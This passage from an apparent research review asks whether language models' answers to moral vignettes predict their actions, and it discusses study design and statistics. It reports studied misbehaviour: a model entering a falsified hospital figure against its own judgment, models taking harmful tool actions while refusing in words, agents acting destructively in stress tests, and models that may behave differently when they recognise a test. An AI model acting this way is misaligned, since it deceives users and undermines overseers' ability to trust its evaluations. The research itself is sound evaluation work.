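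A respondent who answers all 1,360 dilemmas therefore answers many about honesty and far fewer about sacred things or obedience to parents. This affects the result whether the respondent is a person or a model. A planned grid, like that of Kilov and colleagues, can give rare concerns equal space, although GPT-5.4 produced too few acceptable vignettes for four of the 200 cells, most of which concerned sanctity. The grid is also in English and follows a Western theory of moral concerns. Giving every concern equal space also doesn't reflect how often each arises in life, where broken promises are more common than desecrated shrines.

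Generated stories may be narrow in style as well as subject. In *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), models performed better on scenarios from psychological research than on dilemmas from Reddit, across every task and language tested. The researchers think this is because the research scenarios are more structured and give clearer cues, while people on Reddit leave things ambiguous or unsaid. If so, a model's results on tidy generated stories will overstate how well it handles a user's account of her own problem.

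### Stories that point to what matters

The items in OffTheRails begin by stating that the main character "faces a moral dilemma". Kilov, Hendy and colleagues call this kind of help pre-highlighting. The writer of a vignette leaves out most irrelevant details, uses loaded verbs such as "steal" or "save", and ends by asking for a judgment. Readers also assume that the remaining details are there for a reason. In real life, Dana would have to notice for herself that the customer's complaint about Lena was unfair, and the complaint might come in a long email about invoices.

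In two experiments, Kilov and colleagues compared six language models with people who were not experts in ethics. Both groups identified the morally relevant features of a story, weighed them and reached a conclusion. Nearly 600 other people in each experiment then saw pairs of responses and chose the better one.

The first experiment used 12 published vignettes, including three from OffTheRails and three from the everyday dilemmas. Four of the six models did significantly better than the non-experts at identifying moral features, and none did significantly worse on any part of the task. The second experiment used 12 stories from an unpublished collection, which GPT-4o edited to remove loaded language and hide the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three of the six models did significantly worse than the non-experts at identifying moral features in these stories, and none did significantly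 better.

Converted into probabilities, the published statistics imply that assessors would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list of features to the human one about 53 per cent of the time with the standard vignettes. With the new stories, that falls to about 41 per cent, a clear but moderate reversal.

Pre-highlighting may not be the only cause. The new stories also came from a different source and were unpublished, so the models could not have been trained on them. To isolate the effect of highlighting, researchers would need to test models on the same new stories with and without it. The human standard was also unusually high, because the researchers had picked the best of several human responses to each vignette. A typical participant might have done worse than the models in both experiments. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than the other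 participants.

Later work is more favourable to the models. Kilov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 add irrelevant details to the vignettes in their grid. Two experts checked 30 of them and agreed almost completely that the added details were irrelevant. Eight newer models listed much the same moral features with and without these details. The average scores across all types of added detail were between 0.80 and 0.86 on a measure of similarity in meaning that runs from −1 to 1. Lists about unrelated vignettes scored 0.57 to 0.69.

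However, this experiment differed from the 2025 one. The researchers chose these vignettes for their clear moral vocabulary, and the added details did not remove it. They also point out that a model giving the same generic list every time would look perfectly stable. The result shows that newer models can handle irrelevant details around a plainly stated moral problem, but it is still uncertain whether they would identify one described in neutral language.

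Zhu and Lazar question pessimistic results of this kind more generally. Lazar also worked on the 2025 experiments. They reanalysed a different test, in which philosophers had written marking criteria for each dilemma. The open-ended answers of three leading models met 68 to 72 per cent of the criteria. When the models were asked to write criteria themselves, their lists covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. A model's answer can therefore omit considerations that the model would list as criteria. But someone who asks a model for advice sees only the answer, so the omission may still matter to her.

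### Absent stakes

The choices in a vignette have no real consequences, however ordinary the story is. Someone who answers that Dana should dismiss Lena doesn't have to tell Lena. The real-choice experiments with human-written dilemmas found that people's answers and conduct can differ in either direction, and having a language model write the dilemmas would not remove that gap.

Everyday vignettes often also have lower stakes inside the story. Noor's neighbours temporarily lose a park, and the dinner guest risks an upset stomach or hurting a friend's feelings. Researchers can reproduce small harms more easily than deaths, so they could more easily test whether people act as they said they would. For instance, they could serve people a meal they dislike, cooked by a friend, and see who eats it.

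An ordinary story might also produce some of the social reactions that the 2014 critics found missing. People may well think less of a colleague who would dismiss Lena, since they could be in her position one day. Researchers could test this by using generated stories to repeat the critics' questions about flatmates, doctors and friends.

A model's answer changes nothing outside the conversation, but it is unclear whether a model would have anything to lose from a real decision, so the lack of consequences means something different than it does for a person. Kilov and colleagues warn that skill at analysing written cases does not establish moral competence in practice.

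## Whether a model's answers to vignettes predict its actions

A language model might say that Dana should not dismiss Lena, a mechanic whom an angry customer blames for a late delivery. A firm that uses the same model to run its personnel software might hope that the model would not send Lena a dismissal notice either. People's answers to dilemmas predict their real choices only modestly, but this is little evidence about models, which have no salary to protect and no boss pressing them to sign, so researchers have to compare a model's answers with its actions directly.

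### What counts as a real choice for a model

A model's choice can be real in at least three ways:

- *A tool call with effects.* A tool call is a command that other software carries out, such as sending an email or deleting a file. If the model sends the notice and Lena receives it, the choice has a victim.
- *A simulated task that the model takes to be live.* The firm and its emails are invented, and the notice goes nowhere, but nothing in the model's input gives this away. The mouse experiment worked in the same way, since no mouse received a shock.
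- *Ordinary use.* Most people use models for text, and the text can itself be the action. If Dana asks a chatbot for advice and follows it, the answer has cost Lena her job without any tool call.

A choice can be real in one of these ways but not in another. For example, a model might send a real email while treating the task as a test, or give a user harmful advice while treating the conversation as a harmless story.

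As with people, researchers can look for a level shift or test rank-order prediction across models. With models, they can also easily compare situations by checking whether one model sends more notices in the cases where its written answers favoured dismissal. A firm choosing between models needs the ranking, while a firm that already uses one wants to know which situations to worry about.

### Choices between written options

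Many studies of "actions" compare one written answer with another. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked seven models how far they agreed with 56 values, such as loyalty and social power. They asked about each value in 132 settings, each combining a country with a topic, such as work in India. They then had the models choose between two written actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it.

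The two answers conflicted in 14 to 19 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Shen and colleagues still call the misalignment substantial, because they rely mainly on the F1 score, which ranged from 0.18 to 0.56. This score runs from 0 to 1, and here it measures how closely the values a model rejects in one task match those it rejects in the other. It ignores cases where the model accepts a value in both tasks. Models accept most values, so the percentage of matching answers can be high even if the answers are unrelated.

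The published conflicts and F1 scores allow a rough estimate of how many matches we would expect by chance:

| | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the value when asked directly | 21% | 20% |
| Chose the action that rejects the value | 3% | 16% |
| Answers that matched | 81% | 85% |
| Matches expected if the answers were unrelated | 78% | 71% |

GPT-3.5-turbo's stated values barely predicted its choices, mainly because it hardly ever chose an action that rejected a value. GPT-4o-mini's stated values were clearly related to its choices. It is debatable whether every conflict between a stated value and a choice is a contradiction. In one example, a model disagreed with valuing social power at work in India but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines, which many managers do without wanting power.

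*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* ranks 16 values in two ways for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the first ranking, the researchers asked the models which value in each possible pair mattered more. They based the second, called LitmusValues, on the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about AI systems. If a model chose to report another AI's falsified drug trial even though sick children might lose a treatment, that choice counted in favor of truthfulness over protection.

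The correlation between how the models ranked values when asked directly and how they ranked them in the dilemmas was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. Both models put privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas. But with only 16 values, neither correlation differs significantly from zero, so the rankings look unrelated rather than opposed. A general ranking also leaves out how much of each value is at stake. For example, someone can care more about kindness than privacy and still refuse to read a patient's diary, even if reading it would help them cheer him up.

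The researchers call the choices in dilemmas "revealed preferences", economists' term for preferences inferred from people's actual choices. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a wider move towards using the term for models' choices in detailed scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object to this use in *AI Revealed Preferences*. Their criticism covers a 2025 study by Gu, Wang and Han, which asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then told them that they controlled a trolley and asked whether to change tracks. The trolley was imaginary, and Wang, Lobanova and colleagues doubt that the models took the choice to be real.

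The same objection applies to *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), which asked models "Is it right to report?" and then "Do you report?" The answer to the second question is only a prediction or an intention, because the model doesn't actually report anyone. The question is still useful because it can reveal a gap between what a model approves of and what it says it would do.

A model's written answers can seem to conflict without being inconsistent. According to a media release from Harvard's Ash Center, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu gave four leading models dilemmas drawn from moral psychology. In Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026), Kidd says the chatbots rated tragic trade-offs as very difficult but made the same decision almost every time. He compares them to a politician who pretends to agonise. But a doctor may find it very hard to turn off a ventilator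 and still make the same decision whenever the facts are the same. The chatbots' uniform choices therefore don't contradict their difficulty ratings, though they give users a reason not to read much into those ratings.

### Written games with something to gain

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in repeated games where selfish moves earn higher payoffs. In one, the model plays the head of a technology company that can respect users' privacy or violate it to win customers from a rival. In another, it can honour a contract with a business partner or underreport its earnings. The researchers also ran the games without any moral story.

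The share of moral moves ranged from 8 per cent for Qwen-3-235B to 76 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Models made fewer moral moves when a low payoff could end the game early. But Backmann and colleagues didn't ask the models what they considered right, so we can't tell whether a model that violated users' privacy was acting against its own judgment.

Their figures do show that results from one setting can predict how models rank in another without predicting how often they cooperate. On average, the models cooperated in 17 per cent of moves in the neutral games and 41 per cent in the moral ones, but their order barely changed, with a rank correlation of about 0.91 between the two versions. Both versions were written games with similar payoffs, though, so the ranking was more likely to hold between them than between answering questions and using tools.

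### Acting against one's own judgment

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared judgment and choice more carefully. It gave the same respondent two forms of each of 248 scenarios, half written by a Claude model and half by a GPT model. In one scenario, a hospital's average emergency wait is 38 minutes, and it will get a bonus that saves three jobs if the figure is below 30. The respondent judged what an administrator should enter and, in a separate conversation, played the administrator and chose from the same options. One option was to adjust the records and enter 29 minutes.

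In one scenario, OLMo-3-7B judged that an administrator should report the true figure, but it entered the false one in 20 of 32 attempts. Reblitz-Richardson screened the scenarios using the model's choices, and the model acted against its judgment in about one in five of those that remained. The screening could have made this rate higher than the rate for all 248 scenarios.

Part of such a gap between judgment and choice could come from the format, because the model reasoned in writing before it judged but had to choose with a single letter. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote a second version of each scenario without the pressure, removing the hospital's bonus and the threat to jobs. Judgments and choices still had different formats in these versions, but the model acted against its judgment less often, so the pressure must have had some effect.

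Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also showed the gap between judgments and choices, while Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B showed no detectable gap. Reblitz-Richardson ordered each model to take the wrong action to check that a gap would have been visible. Developers made Llama and Tulu 3 from the same base model and then trained them differently, so later training can determine whether a model's choices match its judgments. All these models are small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

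In the two models whose choices differed from their judgments, reasoning about the stakes before choosing brought their choices closer to those judgments. Closer agreement does not always mean better conduct, though. In some further scenarios, following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present, and reasoning still moved OLMo-3 towards following the rule.

Despite the careful design, the "action" was still a letter. Reblitz-Richardson describes an earlier experiment by Strakhov and Claude (apparently the language model) in which nine models judged dilemmas about AI and also acted on them through tool calls. The models reversed their choice in 47.6 per cent of 351 pairs. Reversals towards less intervention were more common than reversals towards bolder action. But each model answered only once in each form. A model equally likely to choose either of two options would reverse half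 the time even if it answered the same question twice, so we can't tell from this figure how much the tools mattered.

### What changes when a model has tools

There are reasons to expect that tools will matter. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, compare a model that answers questions with an agent, a model inside software that feeds it information and carries out its commands. They list four differences:

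- *Inputs.* A vignette might state that the model's developer will replace it tomorrow. An agent would have to notice this in an email, among messages about lunch and a fire-safety policy.
- *Outputs.* A vignette offers a few options, while an agent can combine many small steps, each of which may look harmless.
- *Interaction.* An agent sees the results of its actions and adjusts to them over a long task.
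- *Processing.* The surrounding software may give the agent a memory and make it plan.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary. Some of it shows that tools and planning make models better at mathematics or programming, but we can't infer from that whether tools and planning also make them less honest. Their most relevant evidence comes from a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, in which models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried out the same requests when acting as agents.

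*DelegationBench* (2026) directly compares models' judgments with their actions, though not on moral dilemmas. The study tested when models ask a user's permission. In one version, the model judged an action shown to it, and in the other it had to carry out the same scenario as a task, using tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5 per cent of judgments but only 4.2 per cent of tasks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 40.0 per cent of judgments but only 6.7 per cent of tasks. A manager who relied on the judgments would expect these models to ask far more often than they did.

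The researchers say they can't identify the cause of the drop. One possible reason is that a model judging an action can choose "ask first" as its verdict, while a model doing a task must interrupt its work to write a question. The instruction to do the task may also suggest that the user has already given permission. The drop is large, and it is risky because models ask first less often when they act than their judgments would suggest.

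A model can refuse and act in the same response, because its message to the user and its tool calls are separate outputs. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which models made substantive tool calls during safety tests. In 8.6 per cent of them, the model took a harmful action while refusing or objecting in words. The rate was 50 per cent for Llama-4-Scout and 1 per cent for GPT-4.1, while three newer models made no such calls.

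A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers warn that they haven't checked them equally well in every language. The 8.6 per cent also leaves out every case where a model refused and made no call, so the share of all refusals that hide an action could be much smaller. Still, people don't usually do something while refusing to do it, and models sometimes do, so researchers who test agents have to record the tool calls as well as the words.

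The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between knowing and doing "widens sharply" once models act as agents. It bases this on stress tests in which models that scored well on moral benchmarks acted destructively in invented companies. These results are worrying, but they compare answers to one set of scenarios with conduct in another. To show that the gap widens, researchers would have to ask the same models about the same situations in which they act. The permission study comes closer to this than the stress tests do.

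Wang and colleagues made their choices real in a more modest way, by having 20 models choose between two tasks or questions and then do the one they chose. The models avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The published rating implies that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar, less awkward one only about 14 per cent of the time. A vignette about whether to give an honest answer would not reveal this behaviour, because a model can support honesty and still avoid questions that require it. Outside an experiment, though, users rarely let a model choose which question to answer.

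### Whether answers can rank models

There is less evidence on rank-order prediction than on level shifts, and it is mostly discouraging. In the permission study, the models that more often judged that an agent should act were, if anything, less likely to call the proposed tool themselves. The rank correlation was −0.49, but it nearly disappeared without the two Gemini models. Because the result depends on two related models, it is too fragile to show that the true ranking is reversed, but it also doesn't support the idea that judgments predict which models are more likely to act.

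*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared how 25 models described themselves with the advice they gave. The models first rated statements about how they advise people, adapted from psychological questionnaires. They then replied in their own words to machine-written requests for advice, and another model sorted each reply by which of two courses of action it supported. This is close to ordinary use, since chatbots do give advice.

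All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the more impulsive action over half the time. These two results are hard to compare, because the share of impulsive advice depends on how sensible the impulsive options were. Ranking the models against each other avoids this problem. For each of four traits, the models' self-ratings often failed to predict which models would show more of the trait in their advice.

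Models' answers to vignettes may also be too similar to help rank the models, even if the models act differently. When people were evenly divided about a piece of advice, replies from ten models still agreed at least 83 per cent of the time on average. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Huang and colleagues in which models stated nearly identical values but often behaved in ways that didn't match them.

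The result most favourable to the idea that answers predict actions comes from the LitmusValues rankings. The researchers compared 28 models' choices in dilemmas with their scores on HarmBench, a set of tests designed to get models to help with crimes such as hacking or making biological weapons. A model that writes usable instructions for such crimes has already done harm, so its response is close to a real action. Models that favoured privacy in the dilemmas tended to be safer on HarmBench (a correlation of 0.51), while those that favoured care tended to be less safe (−0.48).

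Six of the 16 values had a statistically significant correlation with safety. We would expect about one by chance if the values were independent, but the ratings are relative, so a model that favours privacy more must favour something else less. Several of the models also came from the same developers. A company that trains its models to refuse dangerous requests may also train them to protect privacy, without either tendency causing the other. The dilemmas could still serve as a warning sign, but they might not work for a company with different training methods. The 95 per cent interval for privacy's correlation with safety runs from roughly 0.17 to 0.74, so the relationship could be weak or quite strong.

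### Evaluation awareness

Students in the mouse experiment were often unsure whether the shocks were real, and models may likewise suspect that a scenario is a test, which is called evaluation awareness. If a model recognises that the firm and its employees are invented, its decision to dismiss Lena may be weak evidence of whether it would dismiss a real employee.

Leading models distinguish tests from ordinary use better than chance, according to 2025 work by Needham and colleagues cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026). In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, each classifier picked out the test more than 70 per cent of the time. This shows that the models' internal activity contains information that separates the two kinds of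 prompt, but the classifiers may be responding to differences in style that don't affect what the models do.

The same paper cites a 2026 Anthropic report on a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned. The model had so often mentioned being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that measures how well current models recognise evaluations and how easily they can recognise each one. The tool includes tests from developers' system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

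In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute measured models' awareness of being tested in two ways. They searched for places where a model raised the possibility of a test unprompted, and they asked models to tell tests from records of the institute's own coding work. The searches miss any suspicion that a model doesn't express. The questions can overstate awareness, because a model may recognise a test when asked but never consider the possibility during a task.

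A model can also recognise a test without changing what it does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found that only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than one percentage point when they inferred that they were under observation. It also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. A high rate of awareness therefore doesn't prove that a test has failed, though it is a reason to check whether behaviour changed.

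A model that recognises a test is only partly comparable to a student who thinks the story is silly. The student may answer carelessly, which could shift her answers in either direction, but the model may behave more carefully than usual, and the test would then make its ordinary behaviour look better than it is.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters less when a researcher only wants its judgment, because a vignette is openly hypothetical and the model can still answer it sincerely. Awareness is a more serious problem when researchers use a simulated task to check whether the model's answer to a vignette predicts its action. If the model recognises both as tests, even a perfect match between its answer and its action may show only that it behaves consistently when tested.

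Researchers can run the same model many times from the same starting point, adding or removing clues that the situation is a test, to see whether its actions change. Psychologists can't do this with a person, who would remember the experiment the second time.

### How to validate a set of vignettes

To find out whether a set of vignettes predicts actions, researchers would need a sacrificial choice that they could make real without hurting anyone. Suppose a model manages bookings for a repair firm. Five customers will lose their appointments unless it cancels the appointment of a sixth, who has done nothing wrong. In the real version, the customers could be volunteers who have agreed that they might lose a small voucher. The study could run as follows:

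1. Each of 20 models reads several hundred vignettes about such conflicts and says both what the booking manager should do and what it would do itself. The researchers repeat some questions, to measure how much the answers vary by chance.
2. In separate sessions, the same models run the booking software in a simulation built from real records. The facts match the vignettes, but each model has to find them in messages and calendars, and may look for other solutions.
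3. The models handle a smaller number of bookings where a cancellation really costs a volunteer a voucher.
4. The researchers change one feature at a time, such as the presence of tools or the number of clues that it is a test. They also include cases where cancelling the appointment helps nobody, and cases where the firm orders the cancellation, to check that the models are able to carry it out.

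The models keep no memory between sessions, so their vignette answers can't influence their later actions, as people's answers might. The researchers should commit to an analysis in advance and publish the results for each model separately. They would still need records of ordinary use to know whether the vouchers and simulated bookings resemble the work firms give to models.

Such a study could measure level shifts well. With 400 independent vignettes and 400 independent tasks per model, the margin of error for the difference would be at most about seven percentage points. It could not say nearly as much about the ranking of models. Suppose that the correlation between cancelling on paper and cancelling in practice is 0.5 across the 20 models. The usual method for finding a 95 per cent interval first converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly constant:

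- The converted value is ½ × ln(1.5 ÷ 0.5) = 0.549.
- Its standard error is 1 ÷ √(20 − 3) = 0.243.
- The interval is 0.549 ± 1.96 × 0.243, or 0.074 to 1.025.
- Converted back to correlations, this runs from 0.07 to 0.77.

The vignettes would be nearly useless for choosing between models at the bottom of that range and very helpful at the top. Adding thousands of vignettes would make each model's score more precise but would not narrow the range much, because its width depends on the number of models.

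The calculation also assumes that the models are independent. Three sizes of one developer's model may share training data and methods, and so tend to answer and act similarly. If the 20 models provided only as much information as eight independent ones, the interval would run from about −0.32 to 0.89 and include zero. Counting each family as one model would be too strict, though, since Llama and Tulu 3 behaved differently despite sharing a base model. Even 100 independent models would leave an interval from 0.34 to 0.63, and there may not be that many to test.

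A firm that already uses one model can learn more from comparing situations. With 200 independent pairs of vignettes and tasks, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.39 to 0.60. The firm could then see whether the model wrongly cancels the same bookings that it favoured cancelling in its written answers. The firm would have to repeat the check for each new version of the model, because further training can change how closely a model's choices follow its judgments.

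## Problems added when a language model writes the test

Researchers would need several hundred vignettes to check whether a booking model does what it says it would do, and a language model could write them in an hour. Foot and Thomson wrote a few cases by hand, and their readers had no part in writing them. When a language model writes the vignettes, the same model may also be the one answering them, and hundreds of them may be variations on one idea. They may also sound like reports of everyday life, although the prompt determined what they are about and the events never happened.

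### When the writer also answers

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) used GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini to write scenarios in which two values conflict. It then used GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini to check whether both sides were about equally defensible and to label the values on each side. All four models come from OpenAI. If someone tests GPT-5 on these scenarios, it will be answering questions it helped to write and approve.

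A language model that writes the dilemmas could distort the results. If it is told to avoid obvious answers, it must rely on its own judgment of what is obvious, so it may look more undecided than another model would when it answers its own dilemmas. It may describe the option it favours in warmer words, which reveals its preference to any respondent that reads those words the same way. Its safety training may also keep it from writing about suicide or sexual violence, making its stories milder than another generator's.

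Researchers can look for such effects with a crossed design, in which several generators write stories and every respondent answers all the stories. The invented figures below show how often three models would sacrifice one person's job to save five.

| Author of the stories | Model A answers | Model B answers | Model C answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72% | 50% | 40% |
| Model B | 60% | 62% | 40% |
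| Model C | 50% | 40% | 42% |

Models A and B each make the utilitarian choice 12 points more often in their own stories than in the other's. A stronger case for the sacrifice in one model's stories can't alone explain this, because it would lead both models to choose the sacrifice more often in those stories. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, because the effect of which model wrote the story depends on which model answers.

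Model C's results show why every respondent has to answer every set of stories. C makes the utilitarian choice in 42 per cent of its own stories and 40 per cent of the others, a difference of only 2 points. But C's stories lower the other two models' rates by 10 points. After adjusting for that drop, C makes the utilitarian choice 12 points more often in its own stories, as A and B do in theirs.

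An interaction shows that a model's result depends on who wrote the test, but it doesn't show why. To investigate, researchers could have model B rewrite model A's stories without changing the facts. If the distinctive pattern in A's answers disappears, A was probably responding to the wording, and if it remains, A was probably responding to the choice of situations. The design should also include cases where one model answers a test written by another from the same developer, since their shared origin may matter.

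In the closest result from moral research, Choi and colleagues found that how often their models chose a compromise or other added alternative depended heavily on whether GPT-5 or people had written it. This hardly affected human respondents' choices. The published averages don't show whether GPT-5 favoured the alternatives it wrote more than the other models did.

### Crossed designs outside moral research

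Two studies ran fuller versions of the design on tasks where some answers are better than others. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models each write tests of mathematics and language understanding, then take their own and one another's tests. They divided each model's score by the group's average, so that 1 is average, and compared the result with the same figure for a human-written test. The typical model's figure was higher on its own test than on the human-written one, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that was average on the human-written mathematics test would therefore score about 10 per cent above average on its own.

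Yuan and colleagues traced most of this advantage to mistakes in the answer key, which a model tends to repeat when it takes the test. These mistakes accounted for about two thirds of the advantage in mathematics and four fifths in language understanding. The choice of questions and the style of writing accounted for the rest.

The effect may be much smaller for moral vignettes with no official right answer, because they have no answer key that could be wrong. But researchers often have a model label the value that each option expresses. If GPT-5 mistakenly labels an option as loyal, it may make the same mistake when it answers, and the researcher will count its choice as evidence that it values loyalty.

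Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, 2025) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 translate into English. Each model wrote texts in languages such as Bemba, which is spoken in Zambia, and graded all three models' translations of them. Every model ranked itself first. Claude's average rank was 1.12 on its own test, but 1.56 on Gemini's and 1.78 on GPT's.

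An independent scoring program then graded translations of the texts the models had written, to separate the effect of writing the test from the effect of grading it. Claude's advantage on its own texts fell from 0.55 to 0.09 of a rank, but GPT-4.1's fell only from 0.29 to 0.24. Writing the test can therefore account for most of GPT-4.1's advantage but little of Claude's.

This evidence is weaker for moral vignettes, most of which are in English. Xu and colleagues chose languages in which models have little training data, and they think each model's habits are much less distinctive in widely used languages. But they also found the bias when the task was to answer open-ended requests. Neither study measured moral choices, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

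Some researchers use several generators as a precaution. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) used o4-mini, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet to write a total of 600 moral dilemmas, "to avoid the bias". Using several generators reduces the influence of any one, but tendencies that all three share will remain. The researchers also have to record which model wrote each story, or no one can check for an interaction later.

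Yuan and colleagues went further. They had models combine their lists of topics, paraphrase one another's questions and help correct one another's answer keys. They also gave less weight to the tests that agreed least with the combined result. The average correlation with human-written tests rose from 0.66 to 0.83. A moral version would need a trustworthy human-written set for comparison, preferably an unpublished one. Relative to other models, some models in this study did worse on every generated test than on the human-written one, apparently because they had seen the human-written one in training.

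### A thousand stories from twenty ideas

A set of 1,000 vignettes sounds large, but the generator may have started from only 20 premises and written 50 versions of each. If one version of the story about Lena and the angry customer leads a model to refuse the dismissal, most of the other 49 probably will too. The effective sample size is the number of independent items that would give the same precision:

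effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

- *n* is the total number of vignettes.
- *m* is the number of vignettes written from each premise.
- *ρ* (rho) is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between premises. It is 0 if two stories from one premise are no more likely to get the same answer than any other two, and 1 if they always get the same answer.

With ρ = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so 1,000 vignettes give about as much information as 64 independent ones. For a model that makes the utilitarian choice half the time, the standard error rises from 1.6 to 6.3 percentage points. A researcher who ignored the premises would report 50 per cent with a margin of error of 3 points, when it should be about 12.

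Writing more versions of the same stories hardly helps, as the second row of the table shows. Every row uses an assumed ρ of 0.3.

| Premises | Vignettes per premise | Total vignettes | Effective sample size | Standard error of a 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 | 6.3 points |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 66 | 6.1 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 | 2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

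Researchers can estimate ρ from the answers by checking how much more the rates of choosing the sacrifice differ between premises than chance would produce. If the overall rate is 50 per cent, a ρ of 0.3 means that the premises' rates have a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. One premise might lead to the sacrifice a quarter of the time and another three quarters, which is quite plausible for stories about different victims and harms.

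Comparing two models on the same stories can be more precise. If both answer all 1,000, a premise that makes one more willing to sacrifice someone will probably do the same to the other, so much of the variation cancels out. But the gap between the models can also vary by premise, so the researcher needs a separate ρ for the gap.

### Stories as a sample

*Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) describes the underlying mistake. Psychologists usually account for the possibility that they could have tested other people, but not that they could have used other stories. A standard test can then find a "significant" effect that comes from a few unusual stories and would disappear with a new set. The remedy is a statistical model that treats both the respondents and the stories as random samples, so that the margin of error covers new stories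 as well as new people.

In *The Generalizability Crisis*, Yarkoni (2022) extends the argument to everything else a study holds fixed. Researchers usually state general conclusions, such as "the model puts fairness before loyalty", but their statistics support claims only about the materials they used. With machine-written vignettes, those materials include the prompt and the generator. A researcher who uses one generator has a sample of one generator, so even ten thousand stories can't show how much the answers would differ if another model had written them.

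Nobody draws vignettes at random from a list of all possible moral situations, but machine-written stories have an advantage over Foot's here. If a researcher runs the same prompt repeatedly in separate conversations, she gets close to a random sample of what the model writes in response to it. She can then draw conclusions about that population of stories, which is well defined, though narrower than "dilemmas at work".

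The sampling problem also applies to sets in which the repetition is deliberate. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) generates dilemmas in linked series of five, so 1,000 dilemmas would come from 200 series. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet paired each of 156 dilemmas with five ethical theories to make 780 training prompts. They estimated the uncertainty of changes in the model's answers to these prompts by repeatedly resampling whole dilemmas, keeping the prompts from each one together. Anyone with a list of which stories share a premise can do the same.

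It is hard to decide what counts as a premise. The 1,000 vignettes that Kilov and colleagues selected come from 604 combinations of themes, or about 1.7 vignettes per combination. If each combination counts as one premise and ρ is 0.3, the vignettes would be equivalent to about 840 independent stories. But the combinations draw on only 52 themes, and if stories that share just one theme also tend to get the same answer, the effective number would be lower.

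### How alike generated stories are

A language model can repeat itself even if the researcher never asks for variations. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) measured how often this happens when a model receives a plain request repeatedly. Output was repetitive 34 per cent of the time for exam questions and 8.4 per cent of the time for creative-writing prompts. A procedure that steers the model away from what it has already written reduced both rates to zero.

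That figure depends on what counts as a repeat, and other measures of variety can be just as sensitive to how they are defined. In one test, the plain method's output after 200 batches formed 2 clusters of related ideas, compared with 17 to 19 for methods that kept changing the prompt. But when the researchers allowed smaller clusters, the plain method produced more clusters than the new procedure.

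Asking for variety does not guarantee it either. Xu and colleagues asked the models for different topics, lengths and styles, yet each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. GPT-4.1's texts in Bemba, for example, scored about 38 out of 100 for spelling overlap with their closest matches among its own other texts, and about 32 with their closest matches among the other models' texts.

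The only direct measurement of moral dilemmas here is more reassuring. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared 72 machine-written dilemmas with 185 that a model had extracted from four classic novels. They used the Vendi score, which runs from 1 if all the texts in a sample are identical to the size of the sample if they have nothing in common. In samples of 25, the machine-written dilemmas scored higher with each of three programs for measuring similarity:

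| Program | From novels | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| bge | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| unixcoder | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| gemini-embedding | 3.3 | 3.8 |

By a second measure, the dilemmas from the novels were slightly more diverse, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The machine-written dilemmas were therefore at least about as varied as the literary ones, though four novels are an easy standard to match. *Les Misérables* alone supplied 88 of the 185 dilemmas.

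These scores can't replace ρ because they compare texts, and only the answers show how much independent information the stories provide. Two stories about different jobs may share few words and still always get the same answer. Changing "stranger" to "brother" could reverse an answer and leave the text almost identical. Text measures are still useful for finding near-copies before a study.

### The prompt chooses the situations

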